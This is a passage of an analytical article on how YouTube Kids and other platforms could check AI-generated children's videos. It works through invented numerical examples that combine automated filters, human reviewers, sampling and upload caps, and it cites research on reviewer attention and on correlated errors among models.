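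YouTube may soon cut pay for AI-made music as well. Kotzer, citing *Variety*, reported on 5 December 2026 that YouTube planned to bar such music from the pool of subscription money it shares with musicians, and might announce this as early as the following Monday. The tracks could still earn advertising money if YouTube considered them original. A week earlier, the music service Tidal announced that it would ban AI-generated tracks altogether.

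### Measuring what stays up

YouTube's main public measure of what its moderation misses is the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its site-wide rules, the Community Guidelines. YouTube estimates the rate by having reviewers judge the videos in a random sample of views. In April 2021 it reported a rate of 0.16 to 0.18 percent for the last quarter of 2020, more than 70 percent lower than three years before. In 2022 the rate was about 0.1 percent.

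The measure resembles ByteDance's view-weighted leakage. It also covers videos that nobody has caught or reported, unlike the 98 percent figure for extremist videos from 2017.

But the rate is so low that the reviewers' own mistakes can distort it. Suppose 10 of 10,000 views went to videos that break the rules. If reviewers miss three of those 10 and wrongly mark one in every thousand of the others, they will report about 17, and the published rate will be 0.17 percent instead of 0.1 percent. YouTube can reduce this problem by having a second person check every video that the first reviewer marks.

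For children's videos, the bigger problem is which rules the reviewers apply. A song that teaches the wrong meaning of a green light probably doesn't break the Community Guidelines, so every view of it counts as acceptable. YouTube doesn't seem to publish a separate rate for YouTube Kids, measured against that app's stricter policies. Producing one would take little work. If about 1 percent of views in the app went to videos that broke its policies, reviewing 1,500 randomly chosen views would be enough to estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point. One person could watch that many five-minute videos in 18 working days.

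### Removing a video and telling families

A parent who finds a bad video in YouTube Kids can block it or report it. Blocking removes the video or channel only for that child's profile. Reporting sends it to YouTube's reviewers, who work around the clock, according to PPC Land. If they agree that the video is unsuitable, they remove it for everyone. A parent might block a video and assume that YouTube will also remove it from the app, when other children can still watch it.

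Round-the-clock review shortens the wait only after someone has reported the video. The chance that anyone does so depends heavily on how many people watch. If one view in 10,000 leads to a report, the chance of at least one report after v views is

1 − 0.9999^v.

For a video with 400 views, typical of Jo Jo Funland, that is about 4 percent. For one with 50,000 views it is over 99 percent. The car song had almost that many views after five months, yet it was still on YouTube when Sullivan wrote about it. Either viewers report such videos much less often than this, or YouTube received reports and let the song stay.

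Figures for how quickly platforms remove videos can look better than they are for a similar reason. In December 2017 Wojcicki wrote that YouTube was taking down nearly 70 percent of violent extremist videos within eight hours of upload. That figure covers only the videos that YouTube eventually found. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the median time they take to act on notices of illegal content, which leaves out the time before anyone reports the content. It also leaves out most unsafe nursery-rhyme videos, because they are legal.

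Speed matters because a video may get most of its views early. A harmful video that YouTube removes after a week and 100 views has probably done less damage than one it removes after three hours and 100,000 views. A platform could keep the early audience small by limiting recommendations of a new children's video until someone has checked it.

YouTube apparently doesn't tell parents when it removes a video their children have already seen. The reporting process that PPC Land describes includes no such step. YouTube could contact many of these families, because the app keeps a history of what each child has watched. It couldn't reach everyone, since families can use YouTube Kids without signing in.

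The case for telling families about a mistake in a video is strongest when the video shows a dangerous act that a small child could copy at home. If a video shows a baby eating honey, a short note would let a parent correct the lesson before a child copied it. If parents also got a message about every misspelt caption, they would soon ignore them all. EU product safety rules that took effect in December 2024 already require something similar of toy sellers. A company that recalls a dangerous product must contact the affected customers it can identify.

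### Other stores and services

Other companies have tried several ways of handling submissions that arrive faster than staff can check them. In 2021, TikTok brought in Common Sense Networks, the company behind Sensical, to advise on which videos suited the restricted version of its app for American children under 13. Common Sense Networks' staff chose from videos already on TikTok, so the restricted version could grow only as fast as they approved them.

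In September 2023 Amazon's self-publishing service for books, Kindle Direct Publishing, limited each account to three new titles a day and began requiring publishers to disclose AI-generated text and pictures. They disclose this to Amazon, not to shoppers, so a parent buying a picture book may never know that it contains AI-generated material. The same limit would cut a channel like Jo Jo Funland to about a sixteenth of its output, unless the owner opened more accounts.

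Steam, the largest shop for computer games, reviews games before it sells them. Kotzer reports that a flood of AI-made submissions has slowed its review process and led it to cancel its Next Fest, a showcase of upcoming games, planned for February 2027. When submissions increase, a shop that reviews first takes longer to release new items, while a site that publishes first lets more bad items through. Adults can wait for a new game and toddlers for a new song, but the delay would hurt the small studios in the queue.

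Apple reviews each app before adding it to its App Store and has extra rules for apps in its Kids category. In 2020, Google introduced a "Teacher Approved" badge for its Play store, based on teachers' ratings of children's apps. These checks work better for a drawing game that is the same every time a child opens it than for an app that writes new bedtime stories. Apple and Google can withdraw an app from their stores, but a family that has already downloaded it will usually still have it.

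## Combining the checks at scale

A platform that has both a filter and human reviewers must decide how to fit them together, and the arrangement can matter more than the skill of either. Suppose an app blocks every video its filter flags and has people watch the rest before release. A harmful video then reaches children only if the filter misses it and a person misses it too, so

harmful videos released = N × p × m × h,

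where N is the number of videos submitted, p is the prevalence of harmful ones, m is the filter's miss rate, and h is the share of the filter's misses that people miss as well. It is tempting to use the reviewers' ordinary miss rate for h, but that is usually too low, because harmful videos that get past a filter tend to be rarer and harder to spot than the rest.

### One day's uploads

All the numbers in this example are invented. A children's app receives 10,000 three-minute videos a day, and 1 percent of them break its rule against showing dangerous acts that a small child could copy. The filter misses 20 percent of those 100 harmful videos and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,900 acceptable ones. Reviewers miss 25 percent of the harmful videos they watch and, optimistically, never reject an acceptable one.

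The filter therefore flags 575 videos, of which 80 are harmful, and passes 9,425, of which 20 are harmful. The staffing column assumes that one person can watch 1,540 hours of video a year.

| Arrangement | Viewing per day | Full-time reviewers | Harmful videos released | Good videos blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People watch everything, with no filter | 500 hours | 119 | 25 | 0 |
| Filter alone blocks what it flags | None | 0 | 20 | 495 |
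| People watch only flagged videos and may clear them | 29 hours | 7 | 40 | 0 |
| The same, but two people must agree to clear a video | 55 hours | 13 | 25 | 0 |
| App blocks flagged videos, people watch the rest | 471 hours | 112 | 5, or 12 if people miss 60% of what the filter missed | 495 |

Having people watch only the flagged videos releases 40 harmful videos, twice as many as using the filter alone. The filter misses 20, and reviewers wrongly clear another 20. In 29 hours, the reviewers also clear 495 good videos that the filter alone would have blocked.

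Large platforms work in much this way. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI removes clear violations and sends doubtful posts to people. In an app for toddlers, though, publishing 495 more nursery rhymes a day may not justify publishing 20 more dangerous ones.

If two people must clear each flagged video and their mistakes are unrelated, the app releases 25 harmful videos. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes, it releases 30. The app would also release 25 if people watched all 10,000 videos and any one of them could overrule the filter, but that would take about nine times as much viewing, and the app would release the same number with no filter.

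### Why people miss more of what the filter passed

In the example, one in 471 videos that pass the filter is harmful. A reviewer would watch, on average, more than 23 hours of acceptable cartoons between harmful videos, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

Some of these videos will also be hard for anyone to judge. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, radiologists re-read mammograms that earlier readers had passed as clear, from women who later turned out to have cancer. They caught 22.3 percent of the cancers that showed only minimal signs on the original scan, but they also sent 16.9 percent of the healthy scans for further tests, so they did little better than picking scans at random. They did significantly better on cancers that the earlier readers should have seen.

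A filter's misses are probably a similar mixture. A reviewer who watches the whole video has a good chance of seeing a three-second fall that the filter missed because it happened between two sampled frames. But if the filter passed a baby eating honey because the scene looks like an ordinary breakfast, the reviewer may miss it for the same reason.

People also check less carefully when they trust an earlier check. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. Half believed that a robot had already inspected the boards, and saw its marks. The marks were correct for the first 240 pictures, but the robot missed five defects in the last 80. Students who saw the robot's marks found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

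The share of defects missed rose from about 15 to 34 percent. With so few students and only five defects, the size of the gap is uncertain. But if the 25 percent in the example rose in the same proportion, it would become about 55 percent, close to the 60 percent in the table, before accounting for rarity.

Managers would struggle to notice this. The students who worked after the robot uncovered as much of each picture as the others, took as long, and rated their effort as high. Checking only whether reviewers played each video to the end would therefore reveal little about their attention. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier research had not found people slacking when they worked after a moderately reliable partner. If that holds for filters, a better filter could make its reviewers less attentive.

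The way an app shows the filter's results can help people find problems. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, asked volunteers to search mammograms using software that marked suspicious areas. The volunteers missed fewer cancers overall, and raised no more false alarms, when they searched each picture before seeing the marks. When they could choose whether to see the marks, they asked for them only 34 percent of the time.

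Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the marks with a written message beside the picture. Across four experiments, the 152 volunteers missed more cancers when the software raised no alert. The gap was wider when every picture carried a message, including "Cancer Absent" on those the software passed, than when only suspicious pictures did. One of the four experiments went the other way, and they couldn't explain why. Even so, an app has little to gain from labeling videos "passed" before its reviewers watch them.

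### Adding a second filter

A second filter is cheap to run, but how much it helps depends on how often it misses the same videos as the first. If each filter missed 20 of 100 harmful videos and their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss 4. If the second filter repeated 70 percent of the first one's misses, they would miss 14.

Engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the results. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains that they don't, because different people sometimes make the same mistake.

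Language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Pairs did this more often when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. If an app replaces both its filters with better ones, the second may therefore add less protection than before.

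*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. For a children's app, this suggests flagging a video when any one filter objects, instead of taking a vote. However, this would also flag more good videos. If 15 filters each wrongly flagged 5 percent of good videos, independently, they would together flag 54 percent of them.

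Comparing two filters can't reveal an error they both make. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) partly addresses this by giving a model both a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. An app could ask its filter whether everyone in the car is wearing a seatbelt and, separately, whether anyone isn't, then send the video to a human reviewer if the answers contradict each other. The method can't catch a model that is consistently wrong. Reading the models' internal activity didn't solve the problem either, since errors measured that way were at least as correlated as errors in the written answers.

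An app would probably gain more from a second check of a different kind, such as comparing the captions with the soundtrack, which doesn't depend on a video model's analysis of the pictures.

### When harm or volume grows

If harmful videos become more common, every arrangement of the checks lets through proportionally more of them. The reviewers' workload grows much more slowly, because most flags are false alarms when harmful videos are rare.

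| Prevalence | Videos flagged | Flags that are harmful | Released by the filter alone | Released if people may clear flags | Released if people watch the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 508 | 1.6% | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 575 | 14% | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| 5% | 875 | 46% | 100 | 200 | 25 |

Between the last two rows, harm rises fivefold, but the queue of flagged videos grows by only about half. A manager who tracked only the queue's length might attribute the growth to a busy week. Counting how many flags turn out to be correct would reveal the change in harm at once.

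Growing volume is harder to handle because reviewers' hours don't grow with it. Suppose the app employs the seven people who can watch 575 flagged videos a day, and uploads increase while prevalence stays at 1 percent. The result depends on what the app does with flagged videos that nobody has had time to watch.

| Uploads per day | Videos flagged | Harmful videos released if unwatched flags go out | Harmful videos released if unwatched flags stay blocked |
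|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 575 | 40 | 40 |
| 20,000 | 1,150 | 140 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 5,750 | 940 | 220 |

If flagged videos go out by default, doubling the uploads releases three and a half times as many harmful videos. At ten times the volume, 94 percent of harmful videos get through. If flagged videos are blocked by default, the share of harmful videos released falls from 40 to 22 percent as uploads grow, because the seven reviewers can wrongly clear only about 20 a day however many arrive. But at ten times the volume, this policy also blocks about 4,500 good videos a day.

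### Approving a channel from a sample

Manufacturers often judge a delivery of parts by testing a few of them, a method called acceptance sampling. An app could do the same with a channel. Suppose reviewers spend 15 hours watching 300 of its videos, chosen at random, and find no fault. If the channel's true fault rate is r, the chance of a clean sample is

(1 − r)^300.

That chance drops to 5 percent when r is about 1 percent, so the channel's fault rate is probably below 1 percent. For a clean sample of n videos, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that a drug is harmless.

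A channel that posts 50 videos a day, as Jo Jo Funland does, could publish about 180 harmful videos a year and still have a rate below 1 percent. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, reviewers would have to watch 3,000 videos, which takes 150 hours.

The limit is weaker if reviewers miss faults. Finding no faults in 300 videos shows only that the fault rate is probably below 1.3 percent if reviewers miss 25 percent of faults, or below 2.5 percent if they miss 60 percent. The limit is also weaker for any one type of video. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, applies the rule separately to subgroups of patients. If only 60 of the 300 videos were about cars, the fault rate for car videos could be as high as 5 percent.

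Sampling also saves little work on small batches. Suppose a channel posts 50 videos in a day, two of them harmful, and reviewers watch 10 at random and hold the whole batch if they find a harmful one. Even if the reviewers never make a mistake, they have a 64 percent chance of missing both harmful videos. They would have to watch 34 of the 50 to have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one.

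A sample also can't measure the safety of videos the channel hasn't made yet. The owner may switch generators, sell the channel, or have posted 300 careful videos only to get approved. Suppose 5 percent of an approved channel's videos become harmful, and reviewers watch five of its 50 daily uploads but miss a quarter of the harmful videos they watch. They would take almost six days, on average, to find the first one, and the channel would have released about 14 by then. An app can shorten this delay by starting a fresh sample whenever a channel's output, style or owner changes noticeably.

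### Watching what most children will see

Most YouTube videos get very few views. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025) drew a random sample of YouTube videos in *One Platform, Four Languages* and found that the median English video had 38 views. The top 1 percent of the English videos had 85 percent of the views, and the top 10 percent had 98 percent.

A cautious assumption is therefore that 5 percent of the videos in the example will get 90 percent of the views. Watching those 500 videos takes 25 hours. If harmful videos are watched as much as others, and reviewers catch three-quarters of the harmful ones they watch, views of harmful videos fall by 67.5 percent.

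An app can do better by combining this with blocking. If it blocks everything the filter flags and has people watch the most-viewed 5 percent of the remaining videos, it needs 24 hours of viewing. Views of harmful videos fall by about 94 percent, or by 87 percent if people miss 60 percent of the harmful videos the filter missed, compared with 80 percent for the filter alone. The combined approach still blocks 495 good videos a day.

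The gain would be smaller in an app that admits only established channels, because their views are spread more evenly. Among one week's new videos from channels with at least 250,000 subscribers, the most-viewed 10 percent got 79 percent of the views (Pew Research Center, 2019). Watching the most popular videos will also catch less harm if mass uploaders make most of the harmful videos and few of the popular ones.

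Before a video is released, nobody knows how many views it will get. Gocmen and colleagues describe three ways in which platforms order the queue for human review. They can start with the posts most likely to break a rule, those getting the most views now, or those that software predicts will get the most views from now on. The two methods based on views also take into account how likely the post is to break a rule.

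Gocmen and colleagues show in a small example why the two rules based on views, current or expected, can waste time. One reviewer can check one post an hour. Each hour brings a text post, which gets two views an hour for five hours, and a video, which gets three views in its first hour. The video then has an equal chance of getting no more views or six an hour for another four hours. Both rules always choose the new video, though half of these videos get no views after the first hour. The reviewer does better to check the text post and wait an hour to see whether the video takes off.

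Gocmen and colleagues turned this idea into a ranking method and tested it in a simulation, using real view counts from YouTube and invented probabilities that a video broke a rule. Compared with the existing rules, it cut views of harmful posts by at least 3.6 percent, or achieved the same result with 11 to 20 percent fewer reviewer hours. Two of the researchers work at Meta, which employs so many reviewers that even a modest saving would be worth a lot.

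In a children's app, though, children are the first to watch a video while it waits for review. A safer version lets a new video reach a limited number of viewers, then stops recommending it until a reviewer has watched it. The table applies McGrady and colleagues' English view counts to the example's 10,000 videos.

| Views allowed before a person must watch | Videos that get that far | Viewing per day |
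|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35% | 176 hours |
| 1,000 | 14% | 71 hours |
| 10,000 | 3.7% | 18 hours |

The view limit that triggers review has to be low to affect mass uploaders. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) report in *TubeStats and TokStats* that a video with 150 views has more than about two-thirds of YouTube videos. A typical Jo Jo Funland video, at 400 views, is well above the median, but it would never reach a reviewer under a limit of 1,000. The YouTube figures are lifetime views for videos of every kind, so the shares for new children's videos may differ.

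### Age, subject and the producer's record

Reach is only one way to choose what to watch. At 20 three-minute videos an hour, the number of harmful videos that reviewers find in an hour is

20 × prevalence in the pile they watch × (1 − miss rate).

In the example, reviewers find 0.15 harmful videos an hour among videos picked at random, 2.1 among flagged videos, and 0.03 among those the filter passed. An app should therefore look for groups of videos in which harmful ones are common. For a rule against dangerous acts, songs about cars, food, swimming or medicine are good groups to check. If 5 percent of them broke the rule, reviewers would find one about every 80 minutes.

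Review mistakes can matter more for younger children. A nine-year-old may laugh at a cartoon character who walks into traffic, but a three-year-old may copy the character. An app with few reviewers could have them watch everything in its preschool section and rely on the filter for content aimed at older children.

A producer's record is useful too, though a channel with no record needs the most attention. An app could have people watch the first 20 videos from every new channel, which takes an hour, and then fewer as the channel builds a good history. If the app closes a channel for harmful videos, its owner would have to start again with the same 20-video review.

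Some review hours should still go to videos that look safe. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out that platforms train their filters on reviewers' decisions, but reviewers see only the posts the filter sent them. A filter that always passes videos of babies eating honey would never get the training data to correct that mistake. Watching 100 randomly chosen unflagged videos a day takes five hours, and it also lets the app estimate how much the filter misses.

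### Upload caps and closed lists

An app can also accept only as many videos as its reviewers can watch. Seven people can watch 575 three-minute videos a day. Divided equally among 1,000 channels, that allows each channel about four videos a week, as many as Jo Jo Funland posts in two hours.

With a cap on each channel, an owner can open ten channels and get 40 videos a week. A cap on the app's total intake avoids this problem. Extra uploads make the queue longer without putting more videos in front of children, and the app can choose freely from the queue. It could prioritize verified producers, or subjects and languages it has too little of.

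An allowlist makes the amount of harm depend least on the number of uploads. If staff choose 1,000 videos from producers whose fault rate is 1 percent and watch each one once, which takes 50 hours, they would miss two or three of the 10 harmful videos. That total would not grow unless the list changed. A second person could check the whole list in another week and a half. By comparison, an app that blocks flagged videos and has people watch the rest would release about 1,800 harmful videos a year, even if people miss only a quarter of what the filter missed.

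### Cost, small creators and choice

Review is expensive compared with what most videos earn. The professional reviewers in the Zefr test of moderation for advertisers cost about 65 cents a video and watched at most a minute of each. If a three-minute video costs three times as much to review, or about $1.95, reviewing all 10,000 a day would cost about $7.1 million a year. Assuming revenue of a dollar per thousand views, a video with 400 views earns 40 cents.

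But reviewing popular videos can pay for itself. If the 10,000 videos average 400 views each, the top 500 average 7,200 and earn $7.20 apiece, nearly four times the cost of watching them. Reviewing the rest would lose money, but an app can leave them out.

A large company could also handle the totals. In the same 2019 study, Pew Research Center counted 48,486 hours of new video, on all subjects, from YouTube's popular channels in one week. Keeping up with that would have taken about 1,640 full-time reviewers, less than a sixth of the content staff Google had promised in 2017. Uploads have grown since, but most popular channels aren't made for children.

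Small creators have a more serious complaint. Holding back new channels makes newcomers wait while established studios publish the same day, and prioritizing by reach leaves unknown creators until last. A strict cap might reduce the income of Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who makes AI videos for a living, but would hardly affect someone who draws two cartoons a month. The app could keep the wait for new channels short by reserving some reviewers for them, and could tell them when to expect an answer.

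Wrongly blocked videos are harder to excuse because their makers did nothing wrong. The checks block 495 good videos a day, or about 180,000 a year. Appeals are the obvious remedy, but people who upload harmful videos can appeal too. If everyone did, the app would again be letting reviewers clear flagged videos. Requiring two reviewers to uphold an appeal would keep most of the protection. This would take 55 hours of reviewers' time a day if every uploader appealed, and far less if few did.

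Closed lists and strict caps also leave families with less to choose from. This matters little to most toddlers, but more to a ten-year-old with an unusual hobby or a family whose language few reviewers understand. Ranking by reach can affect languages differently. McGrady and colleagues found that the top 0.1 percent of Hindi videos had 79 percent of the views, compared with 54 percent for English. If an app used one view threshold for every language, videos in languages with few speakers might get almost no human review, so each language would need its own threshold and reviewers.

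Families who want more videos than the checked app offers can switch to the main YouTube site, where the checks don't apply. Having reviewers watch every video in YouTube Kids would not protect their children. Limiting how widely YouTube recommends Made for Kids videos that no reviewer has watched would protect some of them, because the limit would also apply on the main site, even when a toddler is using a parent's account.
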